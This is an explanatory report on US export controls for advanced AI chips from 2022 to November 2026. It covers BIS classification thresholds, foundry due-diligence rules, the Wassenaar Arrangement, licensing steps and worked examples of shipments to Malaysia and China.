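# AI export controls and the measurement of dangerous technology transfer

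## What export controls are and why AI technology is subject to them

An export control is a legal requirement to get a government's permission before sending listed goods, software or technology abroad. Governments control exports of weapons, and many also control exports of commercial products that an army or a weapons program could use. Since October 2022, the United States has treated the advanced chips used to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models as such products, mainly to keep them out of China.

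An export license ("authorisation" in European law) permits the export of a given item, in a given quantity, to a given recipient for a given use. Officials reviewing an application consider the end user, meaning whoever finally has or uses the item, and the end use, meaning what the item is for. Diversion is the later movement of the item to a place, user or use that the government did not authorize. Proliferation is the broader harm behind the controls, the spread of a dangerous capability to actors who did not have it. Either can happen without the other. A smuggled chip may be used for something harmless, such as rendering animation, and a dangerous capability can spread without any chip changing hands, for instance when someone copies a finished AI model.

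A 2018 US statute defines dual-use items as those with civilian applications and also "military, terrorism, weapons of mass destruction, or law-enforcement-related applications" (cited in Casey, 2023, *Export Controls—International Coordination*, a study for the US Congress). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, controls these items through the Export Administration Regulations.

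The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explains why it thinks AI should be subject to export controls in its November 2026 rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*. The rule includes the development of weapons of mass destruction and advanced conventional weapons, cyber-espionage, and disinformation among the things that advanced models could support. (It uses "super intelligence", or SI, where earlier rules used AI, because an executive order changed the official term.) The government lists chips, but its concern is with certain uses of them. Its new limits on rented computing power, for example, exempt commercial recommender systems, the software that picks products and posts for online shops and social networks, even though that software can run on the same hardware.

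What counts as success for an export control depends on its purpose. The US government has sometimes wanted only to keep its own companies out of a trade, as Casey illustrates with a ban on exporting horses for slaughter, and sometimes to signal disapproval of a foreign state. Most often it has wanted to stop someone from acquiring something, which is the main aim of the controls on AI chips. Success is hardest to check for this aim, because it requires that the chips never reach the intended target, whereas a moral ban succeeds once American companies stop selling.

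### One shipment, from designer to data center

Suppose a company in Malaysia orders two hundred AI servers. A company such as Nvidia, in California, designs the chips inside them but owns no factory, so it sends the design to a contract chipmaker, or foundry, most likely in Taiwan.

US law is hard to apply to chips made abroad, which may go from Taiwan to Malaysia without entering the United States. The foreign direct product rule addresses this by extending US controls to foreign-made goods produced with US technology. Casey recounts that after BIS restricted chip sales to the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei in 2019, Huawei kept getting advanced chips by ordering them from overseas foundries that used US equipment, until BIS applied the rule to those orders.

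If an unfamiliar designer orders an advanced chip, the foundry must also presume that it is a controlled chip for data centers unless the evidence shows otherwise. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the November 2026 rule narrowed the ways to overcome this presumption, depending on where the designer or its parent company is located. The same presumption applies to companies that package and test the finished chips. Without it, a front company could get restricted chips made by describing them as something harmless.

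A server builder then mounts the chips, often eight to a machine, and the server is itself a controlled item. It goes to a distributor, who sells it to a reseller, who sells it to the Malaysian company. US rules apply to each of these sales, since they cover export from the United States, reexport from one foreign country to another, and transfer between parties inside a foreign country. Since 19 November 2026, advanced AI chips bound for Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil have generally needed a license because BIS sees a higher-than-normal risk of diversion there. Distributors and resellers are hard to oversee because they buy in order to resell, there are many of them, and the chip designer may know only the first one in the chain.

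The data center comes last, and it may use the servers itself or rent them out. Customers who rent them get remote access, meaning they use the chips over a network without possessing them. The November 2026 rule requires a license when a data center will supply large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. According to Morrison Foerster, this requirement applies even if the data center takes on such customers only after the servers arrive, and even if the servers' current holder had no part in the original sale.

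A government has the most leverage at the top of the supply chain, where a handful of firms handle every advanced chip, but those firms know the least about how the chips will eventually be used. Data center operators know far more, but they are abroad and have commercial reasons to keep their customers' business private.

### Restricting and recording

A license requirement lets officials refuse a sale and makes the seller report what is going where, to whom and for what purpose. Either function can exist without the other, though people tend to discuss them together.

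In one case, the November 2026 rule requires a sale to be reported but not approved. A company with an American parent can receive chips in Malaysia without a license, as long as the seller reports the transaction to BIS.

Export restrictions that produce no records are easy to overlook. Under a flat ban, honest sellers stay away and smugglers file nothing, so the government may have very little information about demand or supply. Information is also missing when a seller does not realize that a rule applies. In its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had to clarify that a company headquartered in China needs a license for advanced chips even when the company receiving them is in another country. That requirement dated from November 2023 and, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement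 Pause Has Limits* points out, had stayed in force while BIS declined to enforce a different, newer rule. A seller who supplied these chips to a Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary, thinking it was an ordinary Singaporean buyer, would have broken the law without ever filing a license application.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can also make sales easier while requiring more information about them. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) covers Nvidia's H200 chip, its equivalents and weaker chips. For China and Macau, it replaced a presumption of denial, under which officials refuse a license unless they find a reason to approve it, with case-by-case review. In return, an independent laboratory must confirm the chips' capabilities before every shipment, the recipient must screen its own customers, and the applicant must list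 remote users in China, Russia, Iran and five other places. An exporter who gets such a license gives BIS much more information than one who never applied, but most of it comes from declarations by the applicant and the buyer. The laboratory test is the only outside check, and it doesn't show who will use the chip a year later.

### What can cross a border

Five kinds of transfer matter for AI, and they differ in how much trace they leave.

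- AI chips, and the servers that contain them, travel as cargo.
- Chipmaking equipment also travels as cargo. The best-known example is the lithography machines of the Dutch company ASML, which print circuit patterns onto silicon. A buyer of equipment gets the means to make chips for years.
- Rented computing power crosses the border as data, while the hardware stays where it is.
- Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Whoever has them can run the model, and copying them takes nothing from the original owner.
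- Know-how travels in documents, training and people's heads. Export control law calls it "technology", and Casey quotes a 1977 article by J. Fred Bucy, then president of Texas Instruments, to explain the odd usage: technology in this sense is the specific knowledge needed to design and manufacture a product, and the product itself is only the result.

Chips became the main object of control because they are easier to control than most other parts of AI technology. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviews the usual argument, which rests on three properties of computing power. It is detectable, because training a large model takes physical facilities and a great deal of electricity. It is excludable, because a seller can withhold a chip. It is also quantifiable, because anyone who knows the hardware can calculate how many operations it performs, a rough proxy for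 what a model trained on it can do. Training data, algorithms and finished models have these properties to a much smaller degree. The chip industry is also unusually concentrated. A few companies design the leading chips, fewer still can manufacture them, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, so a rule that applies to a small number of firms covers nearly the whole supply.

These advantages are strongest as chips leave the foundry, where they are much easier to count than they are to find two resales later. Ansari observes that chip export controls presuppose the ability to confirm the end use after a sale, detect diversion through third countries, and keep restricted parties from renting the same computing power in the cloud, but that the controls themselves provide none of these abilities.

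The concentration may not last either. Controls give their targets a reason to build their own industry. A 2007 US Defense Department report, which Casey cites, found that strict American controls on space technology had helped create foreign competition, though some analysts dispute that finding. Ansari thinks the period in which a few manufacturers hold the key position is ending.

### From CoCom to the Wassenaar Arrangement

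An export control works badly if the buyer can get the same item from another country, so governments have tried since the start of the Cold War to agree on common lists. By January 1950 the United States and eight Western European countries had set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, to limit what the Soviet Union and its allies could buy. CoCom never had more than 17 members and was not based on a treaty. Members agreed on lists by consensus, and each then wrote them into its own law. For the most sensitive goods, a member needed the consent of all the others to make an exception, so every government could veto its partners' sales. Casey notes that the United States asked for the most exceptions and also cast the most vetoes, and that its partners were aware of this.

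CoCom was secret until 1953 and never published its lists. Much of its value came from letting each government see what the others would sell, so that it had less reason to fear that another member was quietly taking the business it had given up. When the Soviet Union collapsed, the European members lost interest in an embargo, and CoCom closed on 31 March 1994.

The Wassenaar Arrangement followed in 1996. It names no target countries, and its members include Russia but not China. Members agree on lists of arms and dual-use items, but each decides for itself what to license. A member may sell what another has refused to sell, subject to some duties to consult and notify. "Wassenaar is not and cannot be COCOM", a senior State Department official told the Senate in 2000. In practice, the arrangement does more to share information about exports than to restrict them, and even that sharing has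 suffered. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington research group, writes that Russia has tended to use the exchange to gather intelligence, which probably discourages other members from sharing much.

Changing the lists requires the agreement of all 42 members. *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, says that adding a technology can take up to three years. It also notes that the arrangement has no procedure for expelling a member, so Russia would have to vote for its own removal. The process stalled after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, a review of 2025 by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), reports that a Russian veto stopped several additions to the lists. Members could still agree on some changes. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement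 Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) mentions updated entries for lasers, cameras, seabed surveying equipment and parachutes, and the deletion of some temperature sensors, but it does not mention AI chips.

Governments have therefore acted on their own or in small groups. In 2024, France, Britain, Canada, the Netherlands and Japan, among others, adopted national controls on items such as quantum computers, advanced semiconductors and the equipment for making them. The European Union has since extended its own list. In September 2024, BIS began to waive license requirements for some of these technologies when the destination had equivalent controls. CSIS counts eleven countries that qualified for waivers on at least some of them.

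For AI chips, this leaves US law as the main instrument, and the foreign direct product rule extends it to other countries. Kevin Wolf, a former Commerce Department official quoted by Casey, said that some allied governments bristle at US law reaching their companies, while others are privately delighted because they share the aim but lack the legal powers or political will to pursue it themselves.

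### US steps, October 2022 to November 2026

American policy has tightened over these four years, with two clear reversals along the way.

- 7 October 2022: BIS announces license requirements for advanced AI chips, and for equipment to make advanced chips, bound for China.
- 17 November 2023: The chip controls reach companies headquartered in China wherever they operate, and the equipment controls reach 21 more countries, by the count in Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*.
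- 15 January 2025: BIS publishes the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for chips and some model weights; Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* gives 15 May as the start of most duties.
- May 2025: BIS announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule.
- 8 December 2025: President Donald Trump says that Nvidia may ship H200 chips to approved customers in China, as ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* recounts.
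- 15 January 2026: BIS adopts case-by-case review for the H200 and comparable chips.
- 31 May 2026: BIS confirms that the headquarters requirement of November 2023 still applies.
- 19 November 2026: BIS extends the controls to rented computing power, adds the license requirement for five countries with a high risk of diversion, and formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights.

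## How the rules decide which chips are controlled

All of these rules must distinguish advanced AI chips from ordinary ones. BIS mostly identifies items by what they can do rather than by product name. Its Commerce Control List gives each description a code, the Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). AI chips come under ECCN 3A090, and the servers that contain them mainly under 4A090.

Exporters classify their own goods, usually with figures from the chipmaker. AMD (2026), for example, publishes a booklet of export metrics for its EPYC server processors. The metrics are based on an older US formula for whole computers, and AMD warns that they may change without notice. An exporter in doubt can ask BIS for a ruling.

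### Two numbers

The first number is total processing performance, or TPP. In February 2025 BIS reprinted the whole 3A090 entry in a correction, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which gives the formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

A chip's total processing performance is 2 × MacTOPS × bit length, added up over all the processing units on the chip. MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak speed, in trillions per second, at multiplying two numbers and adding a third, which is most of what a neural network does. The formula includes the 2 because chipmakers conventionally count each multiplication and addition as two operations. In practice, the exporter multiplies the advertised speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length, which is the number of binary digits in the longer of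 the two numbers multiplied.

TPP includes bit length because chips work faster on shorter numbers. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers can often do 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers, and both rates give a TPP of 4,800. If the results differ between bit lengths, the highest counts.

Nvidia's H100 has a published speed of about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. Nvidia also publishes a figure twice as high for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips some of the zeros, but BIS counts only dense calculations.

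The second number is performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters. Only silicon with non-planar transistors counts toward the area. These transistors have a raised structure, and chipmakers use them in nearly all processes from about 16 nanometers down. The H100 measures 814 square millimeters, so its performance density is about 19.4.

A chip falls under 3A090.a or 3A090.b if it meets either of the tests for that paragraph.

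| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a, first test | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a, second test | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b, first test | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b, second test | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

These thresholds come from BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). BIS meant paragraph a to cover the most powerful data center chips, and paragraph b to cover weaker ones that a developer with enough money could still use to train large models. It exempted chips with a TPP below 4,800 that aren't designed or marketed for data centers. The exemption covers most gaming hardware but not Nvidia's RTX 4090, which has a TPP of about 5,300.

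A server that contains controlled chips is generally controlled too. Companies asked BIS to exempt civilian machines containing only one 3A090 chip, but BIS refused because exporters could then get around the chip control by building chips into larger products. But the server control, 4A090, covers only general-purpose computers, not equipment such as DNA sequencers.

The number of chips in a shipment doesn't affect their classification, because the formula scores each chip separately. Quantity matters later, when BIS requires license applications for AI chips to state the total TPP of each item, and in the November 2026 rule on rented computing power, which uses TPP summed over a whole data center.

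### Why BIS dropped the interconnect test

The original version of 3A090, in BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), required a license for a chip if its processing score reached 4,800 and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. That version had no density test. The data-rate condition made sense because developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly pass results to each other, and slow links leave the chips idle.

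The weakness was that a chip had to meet both conditions to be controlled. Nvidia's A100, then the standard AI chip, scored 4,992 and had links of 600 gigabytes per second. Within weeks Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing power but links of 400 gigabytes per second. It later made a similar Chinese version of the H100, called the H800. Neither the A800 nor the H800 needed a license under 3A090.

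A year later BIS wrote that some chips outside the 2022 control could provide "nearly comparable AI model training capability". It named no products, but the A800 and H800 fit the description. Slower links cost some speed, and engineers can recover part of the loss by arranging the work so that chips exchange less data. The arithmetic, which is most of the work, ran as fast as before. BIS therefore removed the interconnect condition, so that a data center chip with a score of 4,800 needs a license however slow its links are. (One of its replies to public comments in the same document states that it kept the transfer-rate parameter. The amended entry has none.)

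Performance density deals with another workaround, buying a larger number of smaller chips. Suppose Nvidia cut the H100 into eight equal chips. Each would have a TPP of about 1,980, far below 4,800, but its density would still be 19.4, so it would still be controlled under the second test of 3A090.a. That test has a minimum TPP, however. If Nvidia cut the H100 into ten chips, each would have a TPP of about 1,580 and escape 3A090 entirely. BIS presumably judged that connecting so many small chips would be too slow and expensive to be worthwhile.

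### Chips designed to fit under the line

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, falls just below the 2023 thresholds. Its published speed is 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of 2,368, just under the 2,400 minimum in the first test of 3A090.b. Its density is about 2.9, below the 3.2 minimum in the second test.

The density figure is that low because Nvidia used the full-size H100 design and disabled most of its computing power, and the disabled silicon still counts as area. With the same TPP, the H20 would have crossed the second line if it were smaller than 740 square millimeters, so the rule gives designers a reason to keep disabled silicon on a chip.

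The table below applies the formula to the chips that matter most in the current debate, using Nvidia's and AMD's published specifications. The last column refers to limits BIS introduced in January 2026, which determine whether officials will consider a sale to China case by case.

| Chip | TPP (approx.) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Paragraph of 3A090 | January 2026 limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
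| Nvidia H20 | 2,370 | 4,000 | neither a nor b | under both |
| Nvidia H100 | 15,800 | 3,350 | a | under both |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | 4,800 | a | under both |
| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | 6,000 | a | under both |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | 36,000 | 8,000 | a | over both |

The H200 and the H100 have the same TPP but differ in their memory, which neither TPP nor performance density measures. The H20 has only 15 percent of the H100's TPP, but it also has faster memory than the H100.

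### Why memory bandwidth matters

Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a chip can read from the memory beside it. It matters most for running a finished model. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at 8 bits each, takes up 70 gigabytes. Such a model typically produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the chip has to read all 70 gigabytes for each token. The H100 can read 3,350 gigabytes per second, so it can do this at most about 48 times per second. The limit is 57 times for the H20 and 69 for the H200. For a single user, the H20 could therefore produce text faster than the H100, which would spend nearly all its time waiting for data.

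The H100 does better when serving many users, because one pass through the weights can serve all of them and arithmetic starts to limit the speed again. Arithmetic also limits the speed when a chip reads a long prompt. It is usually the bottleneck in training too, where the H20 is far weaker. A threshold based on TPP alone therefore measures a chip's value for training better than its value for running models. If the danger lies in what people do with finished models, such a threshold misses much of what matters.

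Since December 2024, BIS has separately controlled high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of fast memory chips that sit next to an AI processor, under paragraph 3A090.c when it delivers more than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimeter. But BIS excludes memory that shares a package with a chip whose main function is processing, so the H20's memory did not bring the H20 under paragraph c.

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it would need a license to export the H20 to China. Nvidia told investors that the requirement also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. BIS was now using both properties missing from the published formula to control chips, but it had communicated this control to a single company.

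The January 2026 rule made memory bandwidth part of a published test. Only chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a total DRAM bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second are eligible for case-by-case review, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. Pillsbury, another law firm, describes total DRAM bandwidth as the combined bandwidth between the chip and its dynamic random access memory, the type used in high-bandwidth memory.

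Here the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) seems to have set the limit to fit specific chips. President Trump had announced in December 2025 that the H200 and MI325X could go to China, and the MI325X is less than half a percent under the TPP limit. Nvidia cannot repeat its H20 strategy by designing a new chip to score 20,999, because the policy covers only chips already on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule. At the same time, the government began using the same numbers to determine which chips are subject to a tariff increase, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026).

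### When the foundry has only the designer's word

The published specifications of an H100 are enough to classify it, but a foundry asked to make a new chip for an unfamiliar company may have only a design file and the customer's description. The original January 2025 version of *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) explains why BIS stopped trusting such descriptions. Contracts can forbid a foundry from analyzing the design file, and the chip's performance is hard to work out even from the file. The foundry may also deliver bare chips that a packaging company then combines into a product above the threshold.

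Starting in 2023, BIS first told foundries to treat any order for a product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory as a warning sign and investigate it. It then found that chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors could also exceed the 3A090 thresholds, and the warning sign did not help foundries identify those chips.

BIS replaced it with the presumption mentioned earlier, which puts a logic chip in 3A090.a if it uses a process of 16/14 nanometers or finer, or any non-planar transistors. A foundry always knows which process it is running, so nobody can mislead it about that. The January 2025 rule offered three ways out:

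- The designer has BIS's approval, or a temporary status that BIS calls "authorized", and supplies a datasheet showing that the chip is not in 3A090.a.
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, and attests that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- An approved packaging company attests to the same thing.

Without high-bandwidth memory, the transistor limit rises to 35 billion for exports in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. (The published text gives no figure for 2028.)

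The foundry can estimate the number of transistors by multiplying the chip's area by the highest transistor density its process can reach. This usually gives an overcount, and if the overcount is below 30 billion, the real number must be too. In borderline cases, the foundry can run design software on the layout file to get a closer count.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put 33 companies on its first list of approved designers. They included chip companies such as Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm, as well as Amazon, Boeing and the payments company Block. Another 24 companies were on the list of approved packagers. Designers without full approval could have authorized status if they were headquartered in Taiwan or certain partner countries and had no parent company in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. They had to give the foundry information about themselves, which the foundry reported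 to BIS every quarter. The rules for authorized designers were due to tighten in April 2026, but BIS gave designers until 31 December 2026 to apply for full approval. Those that apply can keep authorized status for 180 days after that date.

The November 2026 rule closed the second and third ways out for many designers. The South Korean reporter 이 (2026) writes in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* that designers can no longer rely on transistor counts if they are located in, or have an ultimate parent in, a country that already faced chip license requirements, such as China or Russia. The same goes for Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. These designers' only remaining way out is the first, approved or authorized status. According to the article, BIS wanted to stop Chinese investors from setting up a front company in Southeast Asia, splitting an AI chip into parts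 with fewer transistors than the limit, and having a Korean or Taiwanese foundry make them.

A designer with a Chinese parent company probably cannot avoid the license requirement, because BIS made such companies ineligible for approval in January 2025. Any chip it orders on an advanced process would need a license, including a phone processor that nobody could use to train a large model. A startup headquartered in Malaysia could avoid the requirement in principle, but under the 2025 criteria it would need full approval from BIS, since it is not eligible for authorized status. 이 notes that smaller designers without approved status had been the main users of the transistor-count exceptions. Many harmless chips now need a license or an approved designer so that BIS can catch a few dangerous ones, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how common front companies are. BIS reported "persistent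 efforts" at evasion through intermediaries and shell companies, but gave no figures.

### Do fixed thresholds age?

A threshold in a regulation stays the same while chips improve. In October 2022, the threshold of 4,800 was just below the A100's score. The H100 scores more than three times the threshold, and the B200 seven and a half times.

Whether this is a problem depends on the line's purpose. A public comment that BIS answered in 2023 quoted Jake Sullivan, then the US national security advisor, as saying that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough and that the US now aimed for as large a lead as possible. A fixed line suits that aim because the gap between the best chip on the market and the best chip China can freely buy widens without any change to the rules.

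A fixed threshold works less well if the aim is to keep a particular capability out of reach. Training methods improve, so a developer can do more each year with the same permitted chips. Ordinary products also get faster and begin to exceed the threshold, so officials spend time on licenses for hardware that raises no concern. BIS anticipated this second problem, which is why it exempted weaker chips not meant for data centers and let the transistor limit rise over time.

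BIS can revise the numbers and has long done so. Its *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) replaced the formula for computers after the Wassenaar members agreed on a new one, and its *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary* raised the threshold again. For AI chips, Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg reported in October 2023 that further updates were likely at least once a year. Changes have come often since then, but most have been additions, such as the memory control and the foundry presumption. The core thresholds of 3A090.a and 3A090.b have not changed since 2023.

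BIS also revises the controls late. Nvidia sold the A800 for about a year before BIS closed that gap, and the H20 for roughly as long before the April 2025 letter. A new threshold does not affect chips already delivered. BIS defended introducing the 2022 controls so quickly on much the same grounds, writing that six months' notice would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment and components.

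A vaguer standard would be harder to design around but also harder to obey. The 2022 rule counted "operations" without defining the word, and companies complained that they could not tell how to calculate their scores. BIS responded with an exact formula for TPP, which also let Nvidia calculate how much of an H100 it had to disable to stay within the rules.

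## How the United States decides whether a shipment needs a license

A chip's classification does not settle whether a particular shipment needs a license. An H100 can usually go to Germany without one, but not to China. It can go to Singapore without one only if the buyer belongs to an American company. An exporter has to work out several things, roughly in this order:

1. whether the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) apply to the item at all
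2. which ECCN covers it
3. which country it is going to
4. who will receive it, and who owns the recipient
5. what the recipient will use it for
6. whether an exception removes the license requirement

The destination, the recipient and the use can each create a license requirement on their own.

### When US law applies to a foreign-made chip

The EAR cover everything in the United States and all American-made goods abroad. Under the de minimis rule, they also cover a foreign-made product if controlled American content makes up more than 25 percent of its value, or more than 10 percent for a few heavily sanctioned destinations, such as Iran and North Korea. For example, the EAR would apply to a $100,000 Japanese machine shipped to Brazil if it contained $30,000 of controlled American parts, but not if it contained $20,000.

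Foreign goods can also come under the EAR through the foreign direct product rule. The rule covers a foreign-made AI chip if the chip, or essential equipment in the plant that made it, is the direct product of certain US technology or software. Every leading foundry uses American equipment, so the rule covers practically every advanced AI chip, including one with no American parts.

BIS has written several versions of the foreign direct product rule, each for particular goods, destinations or companies, and its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) added more. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 extended the version for AI chips to all destinations. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS kept this worldwide reach in November 2026 when it repealed most of the rest of the Diffusion Rule. The November rule also doesn't allow the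 de minimis exception under its new control on data centers, so a seller who knows that chips are going to such a data center can't argue that they are only a small part of a foreign-made machine.

The first step nearly always gives the same result for AI chips, and the previous section covered the second step. Most ordinary commercial goods have no specific ECCN and fall into a residual category called EAR99. They need a license only if they are going to an embargoed country or a blacklisted recipient, or are intended for a dangerous use.

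### Destination and recipient

BIS sorts countries into groups, three of which matter for AI chips: D:1 (national security concerns), D:4 (missile technology concerns) and D:5 (US arms embargoes). ArentFox Schiff explains that an H200 needs a license for any country in these groups, unless the country is also in A:5 or A:6, the groups for close partners. The requirement therefore covers Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates as well as China.

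Next, the exporter checks the recipient against the Entity List, BIS's blacklist of foreign companies and organizations. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg describes one round that added 46 organizations in six countries, including two in Malaysia and one in Singapore. BIS listed them for conduct such as diverting American goods to Russia and misleading officials during end-use checks. Exporters now need a license to send these organizations anything subject to the EAR, even ordinary office equipment, and officials will presume that nearly all license applications should be denied.

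The Entity List identifies companies by name, so a listed company can try to buy through a subsidiary with a different name. In 2025 BIS extended the list to companies at least half owned by listed companies. BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025) then paused that extension until 9 November 2026.

For AI chips, the headquarters requirement of November 2023 also covers buyers that aren't named on a list. It applies if the buyer or its ultimate parent company is based in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo.

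### Use, and what the exporter knows

The intended use can also create a license requirement. The EAR restrict exports for nuclear, missile, chemical and biological weapons and for certain military purposes. These restrictions, known as catch-all controls, often apply even when the item is on no control list.

An exporter needs a license to ship a listed chip to a listed destination, regardless of what it knows about the buyer. Controls on use generally apply only if the exporter has "knowledge" of the use. The EAR define knowledge to include both certainty and "awareness of a high probability", which officials can infer from evidence that someone consciously disregarded the facts or deliberately avoided learning them. A sales manager who tells staff not to ask what a customer does has knowledge in this sense if the customer works on a weapons program.

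BIS publishes a list of red flags, such as a buyer who is reluctant to say what a product is for, orders something that doesn't fit its business, turns down routine installation and training, or gives a freight company as the final destination. An exporter who notices a red flag has to look into it. If doubts remain, the exporter must stop the sale or take the matter to BIS.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) general guidance has let exporters rely on what customers tell them when there are no red flags. Under the November 2026 rule, BIS now requires chip exporters, data centers and foreign foundries to investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect ownership or control from China or another arms-embargoed country. This makes it harder for sellers to claim ignorance, but it doesn't help much against a buyer with a convincing story and clean paperwork. In that case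 the seller doesn't know the real use, so it doesn't apply for a license on that ground, and BIS never learns of the sale.

The last step is to look for a license exception. In November 2026, BIS kept one called Advanced Compute Manufacturing. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, it lets companies send chips without a license to any country not under an arms embargo if the purpose is to develop, produce or store such chips. Without such an exception, a chipmaker might need a license every time it sent unfinished products to a factory in Malaysia.

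### How officials review an application

Under a presidential order from 1995, BIS shares license applications with the Departments of Defense, State and Energy, which have 30 days to recommend approval or denial. If they disagree, the application moves up through committees to cabinet level and, in principle, to the president. The process is supposed to take no more than 90 days. The Wire China, a business magazine, reported in 2025 that approvals had stopped, tens of thousands of applications were waiting, and many specialist staff were leaving.

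The regulations also set the policy officials follow when they review a license application. Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse by default, while under case-by-case review they start with no presumption and weigh the buyer, the use and the safeguards. Neither policy guarantees a result, and a license can carry conditions.

The review policy also affects whether companies apply. When the Bureau of Industry and Security moved the H200 to case-by-case review, it predicted about 100 more applications a year, because companies are less likely to apply when they expect a refusal.

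### A Malaysian buyer with a Chinese parent

Suppose a company in Johor, in southern Malaysia, orders a thousand H100s for its data center. The company is registered in Malaysia and has Malaysian staff, but it is owned by a holding company in Singapore, whose parent is a company in Shenzhen.

Before November 2023, the sale needed no license because Malaysia was in none of the relevant country groups. Since then it has needed one because the parent is in Shenzhen, and officials presume denial. To find this out, the seller has to trace the ownership past Singapore. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend To D:5 And Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) advises exporters to identify the ultimate owners of all their customers, wherever those customers operate.

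A drafting problem left some sellers unsure for about a year whether the headquarters requirement still applied. The requirement originally had its own paragraph in the EAR, but the AI Diffusion Rule moved the part covering the most powerful chips into a new worldwide license requirement. In May 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said it would not enforce the worldwide requirement. In its guidance of 31 May 2026, BIS confirmed that the headquarters requirement still applied, but allowed legitimate data centers to keep using the chips they already had "until further notice".

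The headquarters rule stops a Chinese company from getting around the ban by opening a subsidiary in Johor. But the location of a company's headquarters is a crude guide to danger. A Chinese-owned animation studio in Kuala Lumpur needs a license for chips that a Malaysian-owned data center could, until November 2026, buy without one and rent to a Chinese weapons laboratory, as long as the seller didn't know. Because the guidance came late, companies may also face penalties for sales they may have thought were legal, and Crowell & Moring suggests they consider reporting past violations to BIS themselves.

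Under the January 2026 rule, the parent in Shenzhen can get case-by-case review for H200s that it wants to use in China, but its subsidiary in Johor still faces a presumption of denial for the same chips. This seems backwards if BIS is worried about how much computing power the Chinese company has. One possible defense is that the rule's limit on total sales counts only exports to China and Macau, so it would not cover chips sent to Johor.

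### An H200 sale to China

Now suppose Nvidia wants to sell 50,000 H200s to an internet company in Beijing. The H200 meets the technical limits described in the previous section, so Nvidia can ask for case-by-case review, but it has to satisfy many conditions.

BIS caps total exports of a chip to China and Macau at 50 percent of what US customers have received for use in the United States since the chip went on sale there. It measures both amounts in TPP, but counting chips gives the same result because BIS compares each product only with itself. If US customers have received a million H200s, China and Macau can receive at most 500,000, including earlier exports. Nvidia must also show that the sale won't delay US orders or take up foundry capacity needed for US customers.

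These conditions protect American buyers and keep China's supply below America's. But the cap is a poor limit on danger because it rises with American sales. Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, reports that US licensing terms also limited each approved company to 75,000 chips. That many H200s would have about a hundred times the computing power at which the November 2026 rule requires a license for data centers serving Chinese companies.

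The chips also have to pass through the United States, because case-by-case review is available only for exports from American soil. Shipments straight from Taiwan remain under a presumption of denial. An American laboratory with no financial interest in the deal beyond its fee must perform the required test in the United States. It can test a sample from each shipment rather than every chip.

The detour also subjects the chips to a 25 percent tariff. President Trump had said the government would take 25 percent of the revenue from these sales, but the law forbids charging a fee for a license application. ArentFox Schiff suggests the tariff may be a way to collect the money without breaking that law. The tariff also gives the government a financial interest in approving sales it is supposed to judge on security grounds.

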